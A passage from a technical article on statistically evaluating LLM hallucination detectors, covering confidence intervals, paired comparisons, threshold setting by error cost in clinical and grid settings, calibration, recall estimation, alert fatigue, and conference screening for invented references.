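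The bootstrap also works for PR-AUC, and it is convenient because PR-AUC has no standard error formula as simple as Hanley and McNeil's. Drawing hallucinated and sound items separately, as Li and colleagues did for ROC-AUC, keeps the base rate fixed, so the interval applies only at that base rate. Average precision is a mean over the hallucinated items, so its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{\text{AP}(1-\text{AP})/n_H}$. With 100 hallucinations and a PR-AUC of 0.16, the 95% interval is about ±0.07, which is larger than the gap between 0.11 and 0.16.

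Recall at a fixed false positive rate also needs a confidence interval. McNeil and Hanley (1984) derived confidence limits for it, including for several curves measured on the same patients. For a detector that catches 25 of 100 hallucinations, binomial error alone is about ±8.5 percentage points, so a gain of six catches is smaller than the margin of error on a single measurement.

### Comparing two detectors on the same items

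Two detectors tested on the same sentences share much of their luck. If a test set happens to contain unusually subtle hallucinations, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than either score does. In the formula for the variance of the difference, given for example in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (2026), the covariance of the two scores is subtracted twice:

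$$\text{Var}(A_1 - A_2) = \text{Var}(A_1) + \text{Var}(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2)$$

The next table applies this to ROC-AUCs of 0.88 and 0.85 in the pool with 100 hallucinations. The correlation is between the two measured scores across repeated samples.

| How the detectors are tested | 95% interval for the gain of 0.03 |
|---|---|
| On separate test sets | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| On the same items, correlation 0.5 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
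| On the same items, correlation 0.8 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, the interval barely excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 230 hallucinations to narrow the interval to ±0.03, and about 470 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03.

DeLong's test estimates the covariance directly from the scores. For each hallucinated item, it finds the share of sound items that each detector ranks lower and takes the difference between the two shares. For each sound item, it does the same with the share of hallucinated items ranked higher. The average difference is the gain in ROC-AUC, and the spread of the differences gives its standard error. A paired bootstrap reaches much the same result by resampling the items, scoring both detectors on each resample and recording the gap in ROC-AUC. If the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero, chance is an unlikely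 explanation for the gain. Medical papers such as *Rapid and Robust Identification of Sepsis Using SeptiCyte RAPID* routinely use one or the other.

The same reasoning applies at a single threshold, where only the hallucinations that one detector catches and the other misses matter. Suppose the new detector catches ten that the old one missed, and the old one catches four that the new one missed. The net gain is six, but if the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. If the new detector caught everything the old one did plus six more, the net gain would be the same, but that probability would be 3%.

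Many papers compare intervals by eye instead, which can hide a real difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their own probe, DRIFT, against the older and simpler SAPLMA. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA had a ROC-AUC of 0.751 (0.727 to 0.773) and DRIFT had 0.729 (0.703 to 0.753). They call the methods statistically indistinguishable because the intervals overlap. But they measured both on the same answers, and if the two ROC-AUC estimates had a correlation above about 0.6, SAPLMA's lead would be significant.

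Their results on other models support that reading. SAPLMA beats DRIFT on TruthfulQA for 11 of 12 models, by almost four points on average. The 12 comparisons use the same questions, so they aren't independent, but such a consistent lead is hard to attribute to chance. On HaluBench, DRIFT leads on seven models, SAPLMA leads on four and they tie on one, so "indistinguishable" is a fair description there.

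The intervals may be too narrow. Hussain and Kantarcioglu set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which for TruthfulQA is about 327 of 1,634 answers. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of ±0.053 for a balanced set of 327 answers and ±0.024 for all 1,634. The published interval is ±0.023, which is close to the figure for the full dataset. The published interval for HaluBench also matches the full dataset. Either the scores were computed on the whole of each dataset, contrary to the paper's description, or the intervals are about half as wide as they should be for the test sets.

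### Choosing the best of many

Picking the highest-scoring of several detectors can produce an apparent gain even when all of them are equally good. Suppose a researcher tests 16 detectors, each with a true ROC-AUC of 0.85, on the pool with 100 hallucinations, where the standard error is 0.024. If the errors in their scores are independent, the best of the 16 will score about 0.89 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will score about 0.88, which is still three points above the typical detector.

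The same thing happens when a researcher tries 16 versions of one detector, with different layers, prompts or window sizes, and reports the best score. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of items and reporting its score on another. It is harder for a single new method to beat the best of many older ones, since luck has probably inflated the best one's score as well. Comparisons are more worrying when the new method has many tuned settings and the older methods were run once with their defaults.

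Choosing the direction of a score is also a small form of selection. Li and colleagues decide on the test set whether a high score means "hallucinated" or "correct", so no detector in OpenHalDet has a ROC-AUC below 0.5. This makes little difference to random scores on a large test set, but on 33 programming answers their average ROC-AUC would be about 0.59.

### Graded scores against yes-or-no verdicts

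A comparison can also be unequal because one detector gives graded scores and the other gives only yes-or-no verdicts. A yes-or-no judge has a single operating point, so its ROC-AUC equals its balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and one minus the false positive rate. A detector with graded scores has many operating points, and its curve rises above the two straight lines that any one of them would give. The extra area raises its ROC-AUC. If an equal-width detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 returned only verdicts, at the threshold that gives the largest area, its ROC-AUC would fall to 0.82, even though its recall and false positive rate at that threshold would be unchanged.

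This affects the results for TokenHD, the detector introduced in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. TokenHD is a family of small models trained to give every token in a worked solution a score for being part of an error. GPT-5 and o3 produced the test labels by marking the faulty passages in solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. The paper compares TokenHD with language models that mark faulty passages, so that each token gets a 1 or a 0. The largest version of TokenHD, with 8 billion parameters, beats the best of these models, o4-mini, by 0.04 to 0.09 in ROC-AUC on four sets of math problems.

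The third column below estimates what TokenHD would score if it also returned verdicts, assuming the best threshold and normally distributed scores with the same spread in both classes. The last two columns show the paper's F1 scores with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Problems | TokenHD, graded | TokenHD as verdicts (estimate) | o4-mini | F1, TokenHD | F1, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 0.888 | 0.80 | 0.849 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
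| OlympiadBench | 0.900 | 0.82 | 0.829 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.874 | 0.79 | 0.788 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.895 | 0.81 | 0.823 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

When both give verdicts, o4-mini matches or beats TokenHD on the estimated ROC-AUC and has the higher F1 on all four sets. A poorly chosen threshold for TokenHD might explain part of the gap in F1, but moving it by 0.05 either way changed F1 by only about a point on the two math sets where the researchers tried it. The reversal could also be partly due to F1 being averaged over solutions, while ROC-AUC pools all tokens.

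The researchers anticipate the objection and argue that the difference in outputs "reflects a genuine capability difference rather than an unfair evaluation design". They have a point, because a user can adjust TokenHD's threshold but not a single verdict. But they could have obtained graded scores from the judges too. To create training data, they ran each judge several times on the same solution and averaged the verdicts for each token. Scoring those averages would have shown how much of TokenHD's lead comes from locating errors better and how much from having more than two possible outputs.

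The ROC-AUC and PR-AUC figures also cover only solutions known to contain errors, so they leave out false alarms on correct solutions. In use, a detector will also be run on correct solutions, and TokenHD raises more false alarms on these than o4-mini does. It flags 1.3% of tokens in correct Math-500 solutions, compared with 0.07% for o4-mini, and 4.2% in correct AIME 2025 solutions, where o4-mini flags none.

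Finally, the two AIME sets are small. Each has 30 problems with two solutions per problem, so at most 60 solutions in each set can be incorrect. Those solutions contain thousands of tokens, but the tokens are far from independent, and the paper gives no intervals for the two areas. The lead over o4-mini appears on all four sets, so it probably isn't a sampling accident, but its cause is uncertain. TokenHD also has a practical advantage that ROC-AUC doesn't measure. It scores tokens directly without writing out an analysis, so it takes much less compute to run.

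### A typical reported gain

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more typical improvement. Its method, EAEV, checks answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. It picks out the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer and compares each with the most relevant passage to see how well the wording, meaning and numbers agree. It then tests whether the match still holds after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence. Jia and colleagues use the results to train a language model to mark unsupported phrases.

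They compare EAEV with eleven other detectors on three language models and three datasets. Of these, TSV does best on average. It separates truthful from hallucinated answers by altering the model's internal activations. The table gives EAEV's lead over TSV in points of ROC-AUC.

| Language model | RAGTruth | HotpotQA | DelucionQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 | 4.7 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
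| LLaMA2-7B | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

On LLaMA2-13B, the average ROC-AUC rises from 0.842 to 0.876. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, recall at a 1% false positive rate would rise from 18% to 24%, so the detector would catch six more of every 100 hallucinations. Jia and colleagues report neither the ROC curves nor recall at a low false positive rate, so we don't know whether this happened.

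The paper averages every result over three runs, which reduces the variation from training. This doesn't reduce the sampling error of the test set, which is the same in all three runs if they use the same answers. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't state how many hallucinated and sound answers it tested. If a test set had 250 of each, each score near 0.876 would be uncertain by about ±0.03. A paired test could still find a three-point gain significant at that size, but the paper doesn't report one.

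The consistency of the results is better evidence. EAEV leads TSV in eight of nine comparisons across three models. However, its advantage is small on DelucionQA. With LLaMA2-7B, another rival, ReDeEP, comes within 0.5 points of EAEV on that dataset, and with Qwen2.5-7B, EAEV is slightly behind TSV.

The result also depends on tuning. EAEV examines the answer in windows of 30 tokens. On LLaMA2-13B, windows of 25 and 35 tokens lower the average by 1.2 and 1.9 points, and windows of 20 and 40 lower it by 6.5 and 4.9, enough to put EAEV behind TSV. Jia and colleagues properly chose their settings on validation data, but the paper doesn't describe a similar search for the rival methods, and choosing a good window length can add more points than EAEV's lead over TSV.

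Two details make the numbers harder to trust. The trained model outputs the answer with tags around unsupported phrases, and the paper doesn't explain how these yes-or-no verdicts become the graded score that a full ROC curve requires. In a further test on a newer model, EAEV has a precision of 87.5%, a recall of 81.6% and an F1 of 75.4%. For a single class, F1 must lie between precision and recall, and these figures would give 84.4%. The reported F1 is possible if all three figures are averages over the two classes, but the paper doesn't say whether they are.

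EAEV is probably somewhat better than TSV on HotpotQA and RAGTruth with these models and settings. The evidence is too limited to tell whether the advantage is one, three or five points, and it doesn't show whether a user who can tolerate few false alarms would catch any more hallucinations with EAEV.

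## How should a detector be tested and set where errors are dangerous?

A hospital cannot use ROC-AUC or PR-AUC to decide where to set a detector's threshold. The right setting depends on what happens after the detector flags something. A false alarm may add ten seconds to a doctor's reading, or it may delete a true drug allergy from a patient's record.

### What a flag triggers

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | What happens to a flagged hallucination |
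|---|---|---|
| Block the text | The reader loses a sound sentence | It never reaches the reader |
| Send the text to a person | The person's time | The person may correct it or overlook it |
| Make the model abstain | The user loses a correct answer | The user avoids a false answer but still lacks a true one |
| Look up evidence | A search and a short delay | The search may correct it or settle nothing |

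Blocking is risky in clinical notes, because leaving out a fact can be as harmful as inventing one. The doctors who checked notes for Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, and a detector that deleted every sentence it flagged would add to the omissions. A lookup takes little effort, so it makes sense to trigger one at a much lower threshold.

A missed hallucination gets through in all four cases, but the harm can differ. A doctor who reads the whole note may still notice the error. If the doctor reads only the flagged sentences, nobody will notice it, so a miss is more dangerous.

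### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose a sentence has probability $p$ of being hallucinated. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the extra cost of missing a hallucination instead of catching it. Flagging the sentence has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

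If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss in a clinical note does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%.

In Asgari and colleagues' notes, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, which is already above that threshold. Without a detector, a doctor following the rule would check every sentence, so the detector would be used to find sentences that are safe to skip. If only major hallucinations mattered, the rate would be 0.65%, which is below the threshold, and the doctor should skip a sentence unless the detector flagged it.

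The next table applies these costs to 10,000 sentences with a base rate of 1.47%, using the running example's two thresholds. The unit of cost is one false alarm.

| Setting | Expected misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 147 | 0 | 14,700 |
| Recall 0.60, false positive rate 0.01 | 58.8 | 99 | 5,979 |
| Recall 0.80, false positive rate 0.05 | 29.4 | 493 | 3,433 |
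| Flag everything | 0 | 9,853 | 9,853 |

The 100 is a guess, but a team often doesn't need an exact figure. The looser threshold does less total harm whenever a miss is more than about 13 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Lowering the threshold further pays as long as the extra recall is worth the extra false alarms. On the ROC curve, the best point is where the slope equals

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

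Here the slope is 0.67, so one more percentage point of false positives is worth accepting only if it adds at least 0.67 points of recall. For a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.85, whose scores for sound and hallucinated sentences follow normal curves of equal width, the best setting flags 32% of sound sentences and catches 84% of hallucinated ones. When misses are this harmful, the best setting can be far from the 1% false positive rate that many comparisons focus on.

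### Why uncalibrated scores break the rule

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, which means that 20% of the sentences scored at 0.2 should be hallucinated. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC don't measure calibration, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave both areas unchanged but would move many sentences below a 0.99% threshold.

Some scores are almost unrelated to the probability of error. Darshan and colleagues measured the confidence of LLaDA, a small language model, on trivia questions. Its confidence averaged 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. A user who subtracted that confidence from 1 would estimate a 5% chance of error, but the model got half of the questions wrong.

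Kim and colleagues tested the calibration of their citation checkers by comparing stated confidence with accuracy. The average gap was 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.297 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini had the lowest false positive rate of the language models. A gap of 0.041 is small relative to a threshold of 50%, but it is about four times a threshold of 1%.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. A detector calibrated on a balanced test set will give far too high a probability in ordinary use. If only the base rate differs, its odds can be corrected:

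$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds on the test set}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

At the clinical notes' base rate, a score of 0.50 from the balanced test set becomes a probability of 1.47%. The 0.99% threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.40. Applying the 0.99% threshold directly to the uncorrected scores would flag nearly everything.

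A team can also estimate the probabilities directly by grouping items by score and having experts count the hallucinations in each group. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes such an audit, in which experts examined 160 items that an automatic verifier had flagged in at least one of the study's four arms.

| Arms in which the verifier flagged the item | Items | Truly hallucinated |
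|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26% |
| 2 | 35 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 35% |
| 4 | 55 | 56% |

If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, only the items flagged in all four arms would be worth acting on, and even that is uncertain with 55 items. If a miss did as much harm as 100 false alarms, the items in every row would be worth acting on. Checking a 1% threshold this way takes many more labels. Even if experts checked 1,000 sentences with similar scores and found ten hallucinations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

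### Setting a threshold on real output

Because small probabilities are so hard to estimate, a team may prefer to fix a review budget or a maximum false positive rate.

A team can set the threshold without labeled data, based on how much its reviewers can read. If they can read 200 of every 10,000 sentences, the team scores a recent batch of 10,000 and sets the threshold just below the 200th highest score. This also caps the false positive rate at about 2%, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations the detector catches.

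To keep the false positive rate within a limit, the team labels a sample of real output and uses the scores of the sentences labelled sound to set the threshold. With 1,000 such sentences and a 1% limit, the threshold is set so that ten score above it. Its position depends partly on which sentences were sampled, so the true false positive rate could be about 0.5% to 1.7%. The team should therefore measure the false positive and false negative rates on a second sample that wasn't used to set the threshold. Ideally, the second sample comes from later dates and different patients, because sentences from the same consultation tend to be similar.

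Detectors can do noticeably worse on a second sample. The false positive rate rose from 15.4% to 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 41.1% to 48.0% for GPT-5.1 between Kim and colleagues' two public test sets, but only from 5.0% to 5.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A change of model, prompt or detector is a reason to repeat the test.

### A detector for an energy grid

In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) tested a detector whose flags trigger automatic corrections. They simulated a rural electricity grid run by three AI agents. One forecasts demand and renewable output, and another estimates voltages. Every 15 minutes, the third, a very small language model, uses these forecasts and estimates to control batteries and limit wind and solar output. They counted as a hallucination any number that differed from the simulated truth by more than a set tolerance, and any instruction that was unsafe, unreadable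 or inconsistent with its stated effects. The detector looks for conflicts between the agents' messages, the meter readings and the physics of the grid.

Bahi and Masrur inserted eight kinds of error into the agents' numbers. They set thresholds on calibration days and tested them on other days, leaving gaps between the two sets. When no inserted error was active, thresholds meant to flag 1%, 5% and 10% of sound numbers flagged 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96%. But in time steps that contained a hallucination, the 5% threshold flagged 16.7% of the sound numbers. The physics links the agents' numbers, so one false number can make the sound numbers linked to it look suspect.

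The next table compares GridAnchor with two of the alternatives. The autoencoder flags messages that look unusual, and the digital twin simulates the grid to check the agents' claims. In the test, 3.7% of messages were hallucinated. The last column comes from a separate test in which the agents controlled the simulated grid.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Hallucinated instructions carried out per run |
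|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.984 | 0.846 | 81.4% | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0.837 | 77.4% | 6.3 |
| Digital twin | 0.645 | 0.458 | 56.1% | 0 |

GridAnchor's lead of 0.009 in PR-AUC over the autoencoder has a 95% interval of −0.014 to 0.032, so it could be due to chance. GridAnchor's recall of 81.4% implies a precision of about 76% at the test's base rate. These scores leave out messages whose only errors were the agents' own, because inserting errors doesn't control which errors the agents make themselves. When Bahi and Masrur counted those messages as positives, PR-AUC fell to 0.457 for GridAnchor and 0.489 for the autoencoder.

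GridAnchor's target for the average share of false flags was 10%. The actual average was 10.7% in steps without an inserted error, 46.8% in steps with one, and 18.1% overall. These averages count every step without flags as zero, but an operator who had to read the flags would care about the steps that had them. In those steps, an average of 85% of the flagged numbers were sound.

False alarms do less harm here because the system responds by querying the agents again and, if necessary, adjusting the instruction. With GridAnchor, no part of the grid left its voltage limits on the 16 test days, and the system discarded 32.7 megawatt-hours of renewable energy. A controller given the true state discarded 30.0 megawatt-hours. A filter that adjusted every instruction, without detecting errors, was just as safe but discarded 50.0 megawatt-hours.

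### Weighing errors by severity

The digital twin had by far the lowest PR-AUC of the three detectors, yet it let no hallucinated instructions through, while the autoencoder let through about six per run. The twin probably did better because it simulates the effect of each instruction. Most inserted errors were harmless. Of 257 episodes that began in a forecast or voltage estimate, only three led to an unsafe instruction. The test was too short to establish statistically whether the detectors differed in voltage violations, but it shows why a score that counts all errors equally may not predict safety.

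Recall can take severity into account if each hallucination $i$ has a weight $w_i$ for the harm it could do:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{caught}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}$$

Asgari and colleagues' notes contained 84 major and 107 minor hallucinations. Suppose one detector catches 50% of the major ones and 90% of the minor ones, while a second catches 80% of the major ones and 60% of the minor ones. The first has higher ordinary recall, 72% against 69%. If a major error counts ten times as much as a minor one, the second has higher weighted recall, 78% against 54%.

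The weights have to come from people who understand the harm. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error in AI-written notes from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. An error's frequency is a poor substitute for such a rating. In the cardiology audit, wrong numeric thresholds made up 42% of the confirmed hallucinations, while false attributions, described in the study as the most dangerous kind, made up only 10%.

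The rule for setting the threshold should also account for how severe an error would be. A sentence about a drug dose may be worth flagging at a 0.2% probability of error, while one about a patient's hobbies may not be worth flagging even at 20%. A hospital could approximate this by setting a lower threshold for medications and treatment plans than for the rest of the note.

### Estimating what the detector missed

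Once a detector is in use, precision is easy to measure because reviewers see every flag, but recall is much harder because the hallucinations it misses are scattered through text that nobody has checked.

Suppose a team reviews 200 flagged sentences out of 10,000 and finds 70 hallucinations. It then checks 1,000 of the 9,800 unflagged sentences and finds none. That result would still have a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were 0.3%, since

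$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

A rate of 0.3% means about 29 misses among the 9,800 unflagged sentences, so recall could be as low as 70/99, or 71%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the team would have to check about 3,000 sentences and again find no misses.

The team can make better use of its checks by sampling high-scoring sentences more heavily. It then weights each hallucination it finds by 1 divided by that sentence's chance of being checked, which is the number of sentences it represents. In this example, the team again checks 1,000 unflagged sentences but takes half of them from just below the threshold.

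| Group | Sentences | Checked | Hallucinations found | Each represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Next highest scores | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All others | 8,800 | 500 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 70/90, or 78%. Without the reweighting, the team would count only ten misses and estimate recall at 88%. If the true numbers of misses in the two unflagged groups were 20 and 2, the estimated total number of misses would have a standard error of about 7 under this design, compared with 14 for a simple random sample of the same size.

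The estimate is least reliable for the last group. Finding one hallucination there would add 17.6 to the estimated misses and lower recall to 65%. Finding none among 500 is still consistent with a rate of 0.6%, or about 53 misses. Sampling more heavily at high scores improves the estimate only if the detector's ranking is reasonably good, and it can't rule out a large number of errors with low scores.

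A detector that looks for disagreement can miss errors that a model repeats. When Darshan and colleagues asked a model three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, it answered baseball each time, but the correct answer is football. A second detector that uses different information can help a team choose what else to check. Darshan and colleagues trained one on the steps of a single generation for two models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words. It separated repeated errors from correct answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.60 to 0.79, better than disagreement did.

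### How reviewers respond to false alarms

The cost rule assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are, but frequent false alarms may also make reviewers less attentive to correct flags. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from medicine.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The study was observational and used repetition as a proxy for uninformative alerts.

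Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians simply got used to alerts over time, because acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't steadily decline. If the same is true of hallucination flags, removing uninformative ones should help more than changing how flags look.

Clinicians often override, or dismiss, alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings. One medical center in the review had averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override doesn't prove alert fatigue or unsafe care, because the clinician may have a good reason for it.

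The evidence from bedside monitoring is similarly mixed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them, such as staff ignoring or switching off alarms. At CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to alarms but less than one minute when the alarm required action. Evidently they could often tell which alarms mattered, but a person reading a flagged sentence may have no such clue.

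False alarms can also cancel the benefit of a warning in a simple laboratory task. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, early warnings helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings no longer helped. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

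People overlook errors even without false alarms. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately.

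This affects the threshold. Suppose each review costs $c$, an uncorrected hallucination costs $H$, and a reviewer corrects a share $q$ of the hallucinations in flagged text. Review is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{c}{qH}$$

If $H$ is 100 times $c$ and reviewers correct everything, the threshold is 1%. If they correct 30%, which is roughly what the physicians did, the threshold rises to 3.3%. Reviewers may do better when a flag points to a particular sentence, so a team should measure $q$ with its own reviewers.

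The value of a looser threshold also depends on how well reviewers handle the extra flags. In the running example, the strict threshold gives 60 correct flags and 99 false alarms, and the looser one gives 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms. If reviewers recognize 95% of the flagged hallucinations at the strict threshold, they catch 57. At the looser threshold, they have to recognize just over 71% to catch as many.

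### Screening references at ICLR

The machine-learning conference ICLR faced this problem when it screened its 2026 submissions for invented references. Its software extracted each paper's references and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The organizers acknowledge "a significant false positive rate". For example, the software flagged real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated.

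Area chairs, who oversee the reviews for a group of papers, checked the flags first. The program chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

This means using two thresholds. A modest suspicion justifies a human check, but rejecting a paper requires near certainty. If a wrongful rejection is 20 times as bad as letting an invented reference through, the probability that the reference is invented must exceed 20/21, or about 95%, to justify rejection. No checker that Kim and colleagues tested comes close to that precision at a 2% base rate. They also recommend treating a flag as a prompt for human review, because it amounts to an accusation against a named author.

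The human checks take a lot of time. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. If they averaged 50 references each and the software wrongly flagged 5% of those references, it would produce about 49,000 false alarms. At one minute each, checking them all once would take more than 800 hours.

ICLR doesn't report how many references the software flagged, how many flags were wrong or how many hallucinations it missed. The organizers' three-person check protects authors from false accusations, but it can't find an invented reference that the software never flagged.

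ACL, a computational linguistics conference, had a similar policy. Its reviewers found many nonexistent references, which led to rejections. A later check of the accepted papers, in which human experts confirmed automatic flags, still found more than 100 that cited nonexistent work. ACL withdrew its acceptance of those papers and required the authors to resubmit through the normal process.

### What a usable report states

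A prospective user needs enough information to account for their own base rate and how serious each type of error is in their setting. The table shows what a report could include for a hypothetical detector of hallucinations in clinical notes, with the same error rates as the running example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Positive class | A sentence with no support in the consultation transcript |
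| Unit | One sentence |
| Base rate | 147 of 10,000 test sentences (1.47%), with 1% to 2% expected in use |
| Labels | Two doctors per sentence, a senior doctor for disagreements, and the rate of agreement |
| Curves | The full ROC and precision-recall curves, both areas, and the software used to calculate them |
| Recall at stated false positive rates | 60% at 1% and 80% at 5% |
| 95% intervals for recall | About ±8 points at the first setting and ±6 at the second, or wider if errors cluster within notes |
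| Precision at the expected base rate | 38% to 55% at the first setting and 14% to 25% at the second |

The report should also describe how the researchers chose the thresholds and confirm that they measured the error rates on different data. Where some hallucinations are much more dangerous than others, it should give recall for the major ones separately, with the number of cases. If only 65 of the 147 hallucinations are major, a recall of 80% for those has a confidence interval of about ±10 points.

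Projected precision matters even for a detector with excellent test scores. In the energy study, the language model's own hallucinations affected only 0.38% of its messages. If GridAnchor kept its 81.4% recall and 1% false positive rate at that base rate, its precision would be about 24%, compared with 76% at the test's base rate.
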